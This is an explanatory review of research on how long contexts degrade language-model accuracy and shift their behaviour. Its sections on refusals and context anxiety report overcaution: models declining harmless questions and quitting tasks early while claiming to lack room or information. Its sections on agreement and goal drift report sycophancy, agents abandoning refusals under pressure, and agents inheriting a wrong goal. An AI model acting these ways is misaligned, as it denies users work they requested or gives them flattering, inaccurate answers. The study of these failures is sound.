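Most of the drop in accuracy came from sentences that gave the river a second code. In inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens, five models scored 97% to 100% when there was no second code and 25% to 52% when there was at least one. But a second code changes the evidence. Nothing in the prompt shows which code is right, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. Sentences with the same form but other nouns did little harm in these short inputs. Liu couldn't measure their effect in longer inputs, because those always contained a second code for the noun in question.

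In about 126,000 trials, Liu measured the share of attention that went to the correct sentence, using the eight heads in each model that attended to it most in a short prompt. Depending on the model, this share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how far the probability of the right code fell, while input length explained 2% to 8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B performed well until the share dropped to about 0.35, and then got much worse quickly. This is as we would expect from the attention formula, but Liu didn't change the attention to see whether the answers changed too.

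Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested the effect of distracting text that did not contradict the evidence. Chroma makes a database that developers use to find a few relevant passages and give a model only those, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs work badly. It published its code and tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, with nearly 200,000 requests.

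In one test, models had to find the best writing advice the author got from a college classmate, which was to write every week. The researchers then added near misses, such as the best tip from a college professor or the worst advice from the classmate. A careful reader could reject each of these, but a single near miss lowered the models' accuracy and four lowered it further. The drop was larger in longer inputs. Claude models tended to say that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

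So padding the contract with 100,000 tokens of other confidentiality agreements would be riskier than padding it with 100,000 tokens of a novel. Every agreement has its own clause about returning or destroying papers, and a model could answer from the wrong one.

Accuracy also fell faster as the input grew when the correct sentence was less similar in meaning to the question, although the better models could answer the same questions in short inputs. Moving the sentence among 11 positions made no notable difference in this test.

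In Chroma's tests, all 18 models did better when the researchers randomly shuffled the sentences in the essays and papers used as padding than when they left the text intact. This is surprising because an out-of-place sentence might be expected to stand out more in a coherent essay. Length can't explain the difference, since both versions contained the same sentences. Chroma suggests that the structure of the text may affect attention but doesn't offer a mechanism, and Liu's measurements don't cover this case.

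Chroma also compared full chat histories of about 113,000 tokens with extracts of about 300 tokens containing only the relevant parts. Every model did much better on the extracts, and a gap remained even when the models reasoned before answering. In one case Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates it needed, although they were there. Similarly, in the blank-space example, a model worked out x2 and then wrote that it didn't have the value. But the full histories sometimes contained distractors too, so the gap combines the effects of searching, confusion and length.

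### Reciting the evidence first

Du and colleagues' remedy uses two requests. In the first, the user asks the model to copy out the relevant evidence. The second is a fresh prompt containing only that evidence and the question. For the contract, the person would ask for every clause about keeping or destroying papers, then paste those clauses into a new chat and ask whether the company may keep a copy.

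With essays as padding, this made a large difference to Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K:

| Tokens of padding | 0 | 3,750 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 26,250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 70.6% | 49.3% | 43.4% | 41.6% | 35.5% |
| Reciting, then solving | 76.2% | 71.4% | 66.7% | 69.1% | 66.7% |

At the longest length, moving the copied evidence to a fresh prompt raised accuracy by 31.2 points. Mistral must have copied the evidence well enough to solve most of the problems, so failure to find it can't explain most of the original loss. The model had trouble using the evidence while the essays were still in its input. But the fresh prompt removes the essays, the dilution and the distance together, so its success doesn't show which one caused the loss. The method also gained 5.6 points when there was no padding to remove, so some of the benefit may come from handling the problem twice.

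The gains for GPT-4o were much smaller. On the harder of two question-answering tasks, where the relevant documents were mixed with unrelated ones, reciting raised accuracy from 71.2% to 73.2% at 4,000 tokens, from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000, and from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128,000. The gain grew from 2 points to 4, then fell to 2.2. It should have kept growing if length were the main problem and the copying worked perfectly. Choosing the right documents probably also gets harder as the number of documents grows.

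The remedy depends on the model first retrieving the right text. Du and colleagues left the two small models out of the document tests because they failed to do this and so did worse than when they answered directly. If a model leaves out clause 9 when it copies the contract, it can't get the right answer from the copied text.

### How far the decline has shrunk

Models from 2026 are much better at finding things in very long inputs. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model must give the reply to a particular one of eight similar requests hidden in a long conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, from September 2026, reports a score of 100.0% for inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% for inputs of up to a million. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and 73.8%. The drop from the shorter inputs to the longer ones shrank from 17.7 points to 3.7.

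Accuracy still clearly declines with longer inputs on tasks that require many connected steps. GraphWalks gives a model a long list of links between points. The model must find either the points that link directly to a given point or those reachable from it in a certain number of steps. Agentpedia, a website that covers model releases, quotes Anthropic's scores for Claude Mythos 5. The model scored 97.5 out of 100 on the direct questions at a million tokens. On the step-by-step questions, it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. However, a longer list is also a bigger network, so the search itself may have become harder.

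*LEAPS* (2026) found the same split as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Recall stayed fairly steady, but accuracy fell smoothly when models had to track something through a long chain of changes, where missing one step makes the result wrong. When the task was to learn a pattern from examples, strong models at first improved with length because they had more examples, and then got worse. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, did well on inputs of 128,000 tokens or more, but their scores fell sharply when the researchers made the tasks harder.

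*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, testing 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. A model's score over the whole range was on average 24.3% lower, in relative terms, than its score on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The smallest drop was 8.5%, for Claude Opus 4.6 (from 77.1 to 70.5), and the largest was 60.5%, for GLM-4.7 without reasoning (from 39.9 to 15.8).

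As inputs grew longer in ATLAS, scores fell most on retrieval and question answering and less on understanding code. Gemini 3.1 Pro's retrieval score fell from 85.0 to 49.7, while its score for learning from examples in the prompt stayed at 98.3 over the same range. GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the same version of the retrieval test four months later. When an input was too long for a model's context window, the researchers cut out the middle, so some of the worst results reflect text that the model never received.

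Models also lose accuracy at shorter lengths in everyday document work. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 points, though one model showed no loss. Most models also invented more answers about things the documents didn't mention, and for GLM 4.5 Air the rate rose from 3.4% to 12.4%. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents, most models completed over 70% of tasks when the description of their working environment took 8,000 tokens, but accuracy dropped quickly as the description grew. In the longer settings, leading commercial models were two to three times as accurate as open ones.

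More reasoning seems to recover some of the loss. In *CL-bench* (2026), models had to learn new material from the prompt and apply it. High and low reasoning effort often gave similar results when the material was under 4,000 tokens, but high effort helped more models as the material got longer. All the models still did worse with longer material at every effort setting. Huang and colleagues also found smaller declines in models that reason before answering, though those models differ from the others in training too.

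Most of these benchmarks change more than length. A longer input usually has more documents to reject or more steps to follow, so a falling score doesn't show how much the extra tokens alone reduced accuracy. A high score on long inputs can be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 measures long-context ability with a single test, in which an agent rebuilds existing programs and may use up to a million tokens. The model passed 87.6% of the checks, but the test had no shorter version of the same tasks for comparison.

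## How long inputs and conversations shift refusals and stated opinions

Long inputs can also change what a model is willing to do, what opinions it states and how readily it agrees with the user. Mistakes are harder to identify here because most opinions have no agreed correct answer, but we can ask whether the added text gave the model any reason to change. A book that argues for gun control gives it some reason, unlike random words, though perhaps not enough to justify reversing its view.

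### Refusals in padded agent tasks

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, padded the tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools such as a search engine or a social media account. Some tasks are harmful, such as fraud or disinformation, and others are harmless. The researchers used the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions, so that failures would mostly come from the padding. The table shows the results of putting random tokens after the task.

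| Model and advertised window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, 1 million tokens | Rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast, 2 million | Fell from about 80% to 40% or less at 200,000 | Fell sharply between 50,000 and 100,000, and to zero at 200,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 128,000 | Mostly 10% to 20%, with a jump near its limit | Fell by 10 points |
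| GPT-5, 400,000 | Very high at every length | Stable up to 10,000, the longest tested |

Random tokens carry no information about whether a task is harmful, so the evidence justifies none of these changes. The size of the drop in Grok's refusal rate is uncertain, because the paper gives a final rate of about 10% in its abstract but describes the rate as halving in its results section. Grok did not become more capable of completing harmful tasks as it refused fewer of them, since its scores on harmful and harmless tasks collapsed over the same range.

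GPT-4.1-nano may not have become more cautious with longer inputs. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. The model refused less often with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000, but it kept getting worse at the tasks. The companies that served the models may also have applied their own safety filters, whose effects the researchers couldn't separate from the models' behavior.

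Models can decline harmless questions more often as the input gets longer. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave models a description of a fictional universe and asked them to confirm false claims about it, such as that a star was 500,000 kilometers wide when the description gave 412,000. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 0% of these questions at 2,000 tokens and 89.6% at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 15.4% at 2,000 tokens and 78.8% at 512,000. The models rarely accepted the false claims at any length.

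Haiku could often still find the facts at 128,000 tokens, answering 82% to 87% of direct questions correctly in three of the four text formats that Eliav tried. The model had reason to be less certain after a longer input, but its loss of accuracy did not justify declining nine questions in ten. Someone who counted these replies as refusals could mistake them for improved safety.

Hadeliya and colleagues found that agents refused a small share of the harmful tasks only after using a tool, and that this share grew with longer padding, especially for Grok. A late refusal is worse than an early one because the agent's first steps may already have done harm.

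### Refusals after ordinary work and repeated requests

In some agents, a longer session improves safety. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) tested seven open models on 400 harmful requests, each made after zero to 20 ordinary tasks such as listing files or checking a bank balance. All seven behaved more safely after 20 tasks than after none. Llama 3.1 8B avoided harmful actions 5.7% of the time when the harmful request came first, 38.8% after one ordinary task and 57.8% after 20. The largest Gemma model, which started out much safer, improved from 82.9% to 91.8%.

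An agent that checks a bank balance learns nothing about whether a later request is harmful. The improvement in safety is welcome, but new evidence doesn't justify it any more than it would justify a decline. Because of this improvement, a test that opens with the harmful request may underestimate how safely these models behave later in a session.

Continued pressure from a user can instead lead a model to drop its refusal. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, measures how often an agent that first refuses a harmful request later carries it out. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 8% of the cases where it had first refused and GPT-5.6 Sol in at most 10%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 47% and Mistral Large 3 in 60%. These reversals are hard to defend, because pressure alone doesn't make a request less harmful.

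### Opinions after debate and reading

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the opinions models gave before and after discussing or reading something. In the paper, "belief" means only what a model states or does. In the discussions, two models debated moral dilemmas and whether to help with risky requests. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9%.

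GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its positions when another model tried to persuade it with factual information, and 64.4% when the other model cited endorsements by prominent people. These changes don't by themselves show a fault, because a good argument can justify a change of position. But if GPT-5 had been weighing evidence, the gap between the two figures should probably have been larger.

In the reading test, the researchers gave models up to 80,000 words by or about conservative or progressive figures, then asked them 51 political survey questions. In a separate research test, models looked up material on the same figures themselves and mostly collected short excerpts and summaries.

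| Model | Opinions changed after reading | Opinions changed after research | Actions changed after reading | Actions changed after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |

Some answers would have changed by chance, but chance can't explain much of the 13.5% for GPT-5, since only 1.7% of its opinions changed after research. Opinions also tended to move towards the politics of the text, which chance wouldn't produce. The evidence is weaker for actions, such as which tool a model picks for a politically loaded task. Actions changed about as often after research as after reading, so much of that change could be chance.

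The longer the models read conservative texts, the further their opinions generally moved. Progressive texts usually moved their opinions early or not at all. The models already leaned progressive, so they had less room to move in that direction.

Geng and colleagues then tested whether the relevant passages caused the shift. For each survey topic, they blanked out up to 200 of the sentences closest to it in meaning. When given conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed its opinion in 83% to 90% of cases on this smaller set of topics. They conclude that the overall framing of a text matters more than its passages about the topic. If so, the shift goes beyond what the text justifies, because a general conservative outlook is not an argument about a specific topic such as plastic bags.

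However, Grok also changed its opinion in 77% of cases when it saw only the ten most relevant sentences, and in 90% when it saw fifty. Either part of the text was nearly enough by itself. Each condition had only 30 cases, so the 13-point difference amounts to four answers.

### Agreement with the user

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from each of 38 people, averaging about 34,000 tokens. They then asked models for advice on personal conflicts and measured how often the reply found no fault with the person asking. Such a history may help a model choose its tone, but it is rarely relevant to who was wrong in an unrelated quarrel.

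A short profile summarizing the user had the largest effect on three models. It made uncritical replies 45% more common for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Neither the profile nor the full history significantly changed GPT-5.1's replies.

Artificial conversations with no information about the user also raised agreement, by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini. In MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. Length can't be the main cause in the three models that reacted most to the profile, since a profile is much shorter than the conversations it summarizes.

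*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that all three models it tested agreed with a user's wrong opinion more often when the user stated it over several rounds, even though repeating an opinion adds no evidence for it. The models had answered the same questions correctly, even with the options swapped.

### Early answers that models fail to revise

The order in which information arrives in a conversation can also change a model's answer. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split ordinary requests into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one example, the user asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs. Jay makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, so the answer is five hours. If the user mentions the melting last, the model may already have answered "three hours" and then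 has to revise it.

The 15 models scored about 90% when they got the whole request at once and 65% when it came in pieces, even though they had the same information by the end. Rewording doesn't explain the drop, because the models did almost as well with all the pieces in one message as with the original request. The length of the conversation doesn't explain it either, since splitting a request into just two messages was enough to lower scores.

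Models mostly became less consistent. Their results in the best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between their best and worst runs on the same request more than doubled. Laban and Hayashi found that models often proposed a full solution too early, guessed the missing details, and still relied on those guesses after the user had supplied the real ones. The two reasoning models they tested did no better, and their longer replies left more room for assumptions.

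Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) that models in these conversations can still do the tasks but misread what the user wants. Training results support this. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), Chen, Wu and Leskovec trained small models to answer a request split across several messages as they would answer the complete request. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. Chen and colleagues report that leading models still do worse when a request is split.

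### Fading instructions or copied patterns

These shifts have two main explanations. Instructions may lose influence as more text separates them from the model's next reply, or the model may copy patterns in the earlier text. An experimenter can tell these apart by changing the content of that text while keeping its length the same.

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) told agents in a simulated investment fund to pursue profit for a while and then switch to cutting carbon emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents failed to switch. Most of this failure disappeared when the researchers replaced the profit phase with an equally long message repeating a single token, so distance from the instructions explained little of it.

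Arike and colleagues also kept the user's messages but replaced the agents' earlier actions with nonsense. The agents did worse as the number of nonsense replies grew, which suggests that they were copying their earlier replies. But an agent that copies nonsense fails to trade at all, which is different from adopting the wrong goal. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These kept to a profit goal almost perfectly for 30 steps while messages urged them to care about emissions. But when they continued a transcript in which an older model had strayed over 30 steps, several of them strayed too. The instructions were the same, so the difference came from the behavior recorded in the transcript. Only GPT-5.1 resisted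 consistently across these tests. In some cases, the others bought the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited, so part of the problem was a failure to undo earlier mistakes.

Copying also helps explain why models agree with users. In Prasad's *The Behavioral Ratchet* (2026), six models read a conversation in which the assistant had either agreed with or corrected the user, and were then given a new claim that was usually false. They endorsed the claim 1.6 to 2.7 times as often after agreement as after correction. Filling the context window changed the rate much less in models with at least 24 billion parameters, by −1.8 to +3.4 percentage points. The models did not need the user's record to reject most of the claims, which were plainly false, although a user who has often been wrong does deserve less trust. The conversations repeated a few templates, so the pattern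 of agreement or correction was stronger than it would be in ordinary use.

Laban and Hayashi's results suggest that both explanations are partly right. When the simulated user restated the whole request at the end, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, as we would expect if earlier messages had lost influence, though the model also got an extra attempt. It scored 90.9% when the same pieces of the request came in a single message with no conversation before it. The remaining gap must come from the earlier conversation, which included the model's own wrong answers.

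Sun and colleagues' agents became safer after completing ordinary tasks, and neither explanation accounts for this well. If instructions faded, more text should have made the agents less safe, and if agents simply copied compliance, 20 completed tasks should have made them more willing to carry out a harmful one. The agents became safer even when the researchers replaced all their earlier replies with agreeable phrases such as "Sure, I can help." In that version, the agents did some copying. They learned to reply in words and often stopped using their tools, which would itself prevent some harm. Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary tasks make a model act more like a careful agent, but they didn't test this directly.

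The padding in the AgentHarm tasks was random tokens, which contain no behavior to copy, so copying can't explain the refusals. Performance fell faster when the padding came after the task than when it came before, which fits the idea that instructions lose influence as more text follows them. But that doesn't explain why refusals rose in GPT-4.1-nano and fell in Grok 4 Fast.

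## How models behave when they expect to run out of context

The effects described so far come from text already in the context window, but an agent can also change how it works because it expects the window to fill up. Developers call it "context anxiety" when a model cuts work short because it expects to run out of tokens, though enough remain. For example, an agent checking 40 confidentiality agreements might stop after the twelfth and write a summary because it is "running low on context", although it has used only 60,000 of its 200,000 tokens. The term describes behavior and doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

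Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) introduced the term "context anxiety" for Sonnet 4.5's habit of underestimating its remaining tokens and taking shortcuts. The model's estimates were very precise but wrong, and it left tasks unfinished when it had plenty of room. As it neared the end of its window, it began to summarize its progress and settled on fixes more quickly, which is sensible if the window is almost full.

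Cognition's engineers first tried to fix this with forceful instructions at the start of the prompt. That wasn't enough, so they repeated the instructions at the end. They had more success with the approach described earlier, giving the model a larger context window but keeping the old cap on usage.

Sonnet 4.5 also wrote more notes to itself when its window was shorter, and it sometimes used more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem. The notes could leave out important details of the task. The model ran many tool calls at once early in a session and became more cautious near the limit. Cognition took this as a sign that Anthropic had trained the model to allow for the length of its tools' output.

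### Where the expectation comes from

Anthropic's October 2025 system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 describes training the model to take its remaining context into account. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and the training strengthens whatever earns a reward. As the practice tasks got longer, models more often hit the end of the context window, so Anthropic gave Haiku precise information about how much of the window it had used. The model learned to wrap up when the limit was close and to keep reasoning when it was further away. Together with other measures, this reduced what Anthropic calls "laziness", which includes stopping early and cutting corners.

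Anthropic taught models to track their context partly to keep them from stopping early. But a model that has learned to wrap up near the limit will also wrap up too early if it underestimates how much context it has left. That would explain most of what Cognition saw, even if the model feels nothing like fear.

It doesn't explain why the estimates were wrong. According to Anthropic's documentation on context windows, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive their total token budget at the start of a conversation and an update after each tool call, for example that they have used 35,000 of a million tokens and have 965,000 left. A model that gets these messages shouldn't have to estimate how much context it has left.

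On newer models, a developer's mistake can make the count of the remaining budget too low. Anthropic warns about this for task budgets, its optional countdown for agents. If a program resends the whole conversation with each request and also reduces the remaining budget each time, the countdown falls too quickly and the model finishes early, which would be reasonable if the count were correct.

### Why Anthropic cleared the history and later stopped

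In a 2026 account of building whole applications with agents, an engineer at Anthropic explains how the company worked around the problem. The usual way to keep a long session going is compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary so that the same agent can carry on. Sonnet 4.5 cut work short so often that compaction alone didn't give good results on long tasks. The engineers switched to context resets:

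1. The agent writes a structured handoff that describes the state of the work and the next steps.
2. The harness, the software that runs the agent, clears the context window completely.
3. A new agent reads the handoff and continues.

In the example of the 40 agreements, the new agent would start with the findings from the first 12 and a list of the other 28. Resets take extra tokens and time, and the new agent starts without any information the handoff left out.

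The engineer's explanation is that compaction doesn't give the agent a clean slate. But compaction frees up much of the window, so it is unclear why an agent with a shortened history would still stop early. Perhaps the agent can see from the summary that a long session is under way, but the engineer reports no test of this. Models also lose track of long tasks as the window fills, and resets help with that too, so the improvement after a reset doesn't show how much harm the early stopping had done.

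After Anthropic moved to Claude Opus 4.5, the engineer went back to one continuous session with compaction, having found that the new model "largely removed" the early stopping. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behavior "was gone" and that the resets had become "dead weight". Neither account gives a rate, so we can't tell whether early stopping became rare or disappeared. The later Opus 4.6 worked coherently on a music program for over two hours without the smaller stages that Opus 4.5 had needed.

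### Early stopping in current models

By December 2026, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had built-in context awareness, and Anthropic had retired Sonnet 4.5 from its own platforms. Developers can still show other models a token count. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, in rare cases during very long sessions, the model suggests starting a new session, offers to summarize and hand over, or trims its own work. This happens most often when the harness shows a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic recommends hiding the count or, if it must be shown, telling the model that it has ample context left.

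Cognition found the same pattern in a much older model. The advice seems to conflict with task budgets, which deliberately show Fable 5 a countdown, but a developer who sets a task budget wants the model to economize.

Models also stop early for reasons that may be unrelated to running out of tokens. Fable 5 sometimes ends its turn by announcing the next step without taking it, or by asking permission for work the user has already requested. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* reports the same habit and offers a prompt to prevent it. The prompt includes an instruction not to stop because the session is long, but much of its effect comes from the opening, which says that the user isn't watching. This suggests that many of these stops come from a habit of checking in with the user.

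The list of guides in Anthropic's best practices still mentions finishing long tasks for Fable 5.2 and early stopping in long agent prompts for Haiku 5.5. An agent that stops early may not have expected to run out of context.

### The Tower of Hanoi experiment

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) was the first systematic attempt to measure context anxiety. The study used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 1,023 for ten and 4,095 for twelve. The method is the same at every size, so researchers know how long a full answer has to be.

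The researchers gave six models 270 problems each, 30 at each of nine sizes from 2 to 12 disks, and asked for every move on its own line. Connection errors left 1,585 of a possible 1,620 answers. A judge model then checked the reasoning behind each answer for statements that the full answer would be too long or impractical to write out. The researchers called a failure "anxiety-driven" if the model gave up while making such a claim and "capability-driven" if it tried and got the moves wrong.

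| Model | Anxiety-driven share of failures | Accuracy, 8 disks | Accuracy, 10 disks | Accuracy, 12 disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 41% | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 29% | 5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 34% | 7% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 61% | 22% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 55% | 16% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

Sonnet 4.5, the model that prompted the term "context anxiety", has the second-lowest share, while Sonnet 3.7, which has no built-in awareness of its context, has the highest. The experiment may therefore measure something different from what Cognition saw, which was a model rushing the end of a long job rather than objecting to a long list at the outset.

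The researchers also tested whether models misjudge how many tokens they need. After each answer, they showed the model its own solution, asked how many tokens it contained, and calculated

T = estimated tokens / actual tokens

A value of 1 means a perfect estimate. The analysis limited the influence of the most extreme 1% of values at each end. Models overestimated by about 24% when the judge had flagged a complaint about length, and underestimated by 19% otherwise.

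After adjusting for the model and the number of disks, flagged answers were 15.3 percentage points less likely to be correct. Among correct answers, flagged ones used about 2,300 (54%) more tokens. Igbinedion and colleagues suggest that models overestimate how many tokens a solution requires and so give up on problems they could have solved.

### Whether the full answer would have fit

This explanation holds only if the models had enough tokens. A line such as "Move disk 1 from Peg A to Peg B" contains nine words, numbers and letters, plus a line break. If each of these takes one token, 4,095 moves take about 41,000 tokens, which would fit within every model's output limit. But Igbinedion and colleagues give higher figures in their appendix, about 13 tokens per move for most models and 25 for Claude.

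| Model | Output limit | Tokens for 4,095 moves | Left for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5 | 64,000 | About 102,000 | None |
| DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 60,000 | About 53,000 | About 7,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65,536 | About 53,000 | About 12,000 |
| o4-mini | 128,000 | About 53,000 | About 75,000 |

The last column assumes that reasoning counts towards the same limit, as it does for Claude. On these figures, a Claude model that said it couldn't list all the moves for 12 disks was right, and context anxiety didn't cause its failure. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 had little room to spare.

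The researchers nevertheless state that every full answer would have fit. They also list an accuracy of 2% for Sonnet 4.5 at 12 disks, which would be impossible if a correct answer took 102,000 tokens, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. The 2% is also odd for 30 problems, since a single success would be 3.3%.

The conflict affects only the largest puzzles. A ten-disk solution takes about 13,000 tokens, or 26,000 for Claude, which is well within the limits. Judging by the listed accuracies, about a third of Sonnet 3.7's failures came at 12 disks. If all of those counted as anxiety-driven, leaving them out would lower the anxiety-driven share of its failures from 73.4% to about 59%. Sonnet 3.7 would still have abandoned many lists it had room to write.

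### Whether overestimating is the cause

The models gave their estimates after they had answered, so the estimates can't show what the models expected beforehand. Giving up could even cause a high estimate rather than result from it. A model that has written only part of a list might estimate the length of the whole list, which would push T above 1. The models were also asked only about the final answer, while the output limit usually has to cover the reasoning too.

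A better test would change the limit the model expects while keeping the puzzles and the real limit the same. For example, researchers could tell the model that it has 60,000 tokens in half of the runs and a million in the other half. Igbinedion and colleagues never mentioned a limit in their puzzle prompt, so they compared answers that happened to contain complaints with answers that didn't. Cognition's use of a larger window is closer to the test described here.

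The lower accuracy of flagged answers also has a simpler explanation, which is that a model gets no credit if it declines to write out the moves, whatever its reason. The models did not always give up quickly, either. Among incorrect answers, those with complaints used more tokens on average than those without, perhaps because they came from larger puzzles.

Some models may decline because they have learned not to write thousands of repetitive lines. Few users want to read 4,095 moves, and a short description of the method would often be more useful. The judge is instructed to count any statement that a full list would be impractical, whether or not the model mentions running out of tokens, so it would flag a model that had an exact estimate of its remaining tokens but declined because the list seemed pointless. Declining is still a failure here, because the prompt asked for every move, but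 better token estimates wouldn't fix it.

The labels are also unreliable. When six judge models repeated the detection, they agreed with one another 77.9% of the time. Three people who labeled 50 samples agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.48 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Compared with the people's consensus, the judges wrongly flagged 21.2% of the samples without complaints and missed 20.0% of those with them. If that false-alarm rate applied to every model, about a fifth of failures would count as anxiety-driven even in a model that never complained. Three of the six models being judged fall below that, so the false-alarm rate must vary between models, which makes them hard to compare.

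Igbinedion and colleagues also tested the models on finding the shortest path through a grid. Answers with complaints were again less accurate. But correct answers with complaints were shorter than correct answers without them, whereas in the Tower of Hanoi they were longer. The 54% increase in tokens therefore doesn't seem to be a general effect of context anxiety.

### What fine-tuning changed

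The researchers then tried to train the behavior out of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model. They collected correct solutions from several models, removed any containing complaints about length, and trained the small model on the reasoning in the rest. They trained it on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested it on puzzles with odd numbers, to check that it wasn't just memorizing solutions. As a control, they trained another copy on the same amount of data without removing the complaints.

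The share of answers containing complaints fell from 5% to 2% with three disks, from 28% to 12% with five, and from 63% to 34% with seven. The table shows how many of 30 problems each version solved, calculated from the published percentages.

| Problem | Before training | Trained without complaints | Trained on all correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 3 disks | 29 | 29 | 28 |
| Hanoi, 5 disks | 23 | 25 | 14 |
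| Hanoi, 7 disks | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Path, 5×5 grid | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Path, 7×7 grid | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Path, 9×9 grid | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At seven disks, complaints fell by almost half but the model solved only one more problem, so it was mostly failing for other reasons. Removing the complaints from the training data did seem to help at five disks, where the filtered version solved 25 problems and the control 14. On the 5×5 grids, both versions improved by similar amounts, so most of that gain probably came from training on correct solutions of any kind.

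A model trained on reasoning without complaints may just learn not to write them down, and the judge can only detect written complaints. But the trained model also worked for longer, writing up to 38,000 tokens in some failed attempts, so the training seems to have made it more persistent. This result and the change between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 both fit the idea that giving up early is a learned habit.

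### A small test with a false budget

An informal blog post, *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* (2026), tested whether token limits affected Sonnet 4.5's ordinary work. Its author had read about an internal activation pattern that Anthropic calls "desperate". The test varied the announced limit across 250 requests, which covered five short tasks such as fixing bugs and answering questions from documents.

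In one condition, the prompt said that about 500 tokens remained, although the real limit was much higher. All 50 answers were correct, as were all 25 answers to the request without that statement. On a task that asked for a plan followed by code, the statement made the plan 35% shorter relative to the code. A real limit of 250 tokens, which the prompt didn't mention, cut off 82% of answers, and only 56% counted as correct.

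Each task had only ten runs with the announced budget, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of about one in four. The scoring searched for expected patterns in the text, so an answer could count as correct even if the limit had cut it off. The tasks were also far shorter than the jobs on which Cognition saw Sonnet 4.5 take shortcuts. Still, a low announced budget doesn't always make this model's answers worse, and on short tasks it may help the model plan an answer that fits.

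## How the size of the reasoning budget changes the answer

In the contract example, the capped model still gave an answer, though it hadn't checked for exceptions. A capped model may also stop before it gives any answer. Many studies score that as an error, which makes small budgets seem to produce more wrong answers than they do. On some questions, models with large budgets do worse the longer they reason.

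### How developers set a budget

Developers can cap the number of reasoning tokens or choose an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, which changes how much the model tends to reason without setting an exact number. They can also train a model to aim for a requested length by rewarding it for finishing near that length.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models phrases ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink", along with token budgets. The models reasoned for longer when asked for more, but the actual lengths matched the requested ones only loosely.

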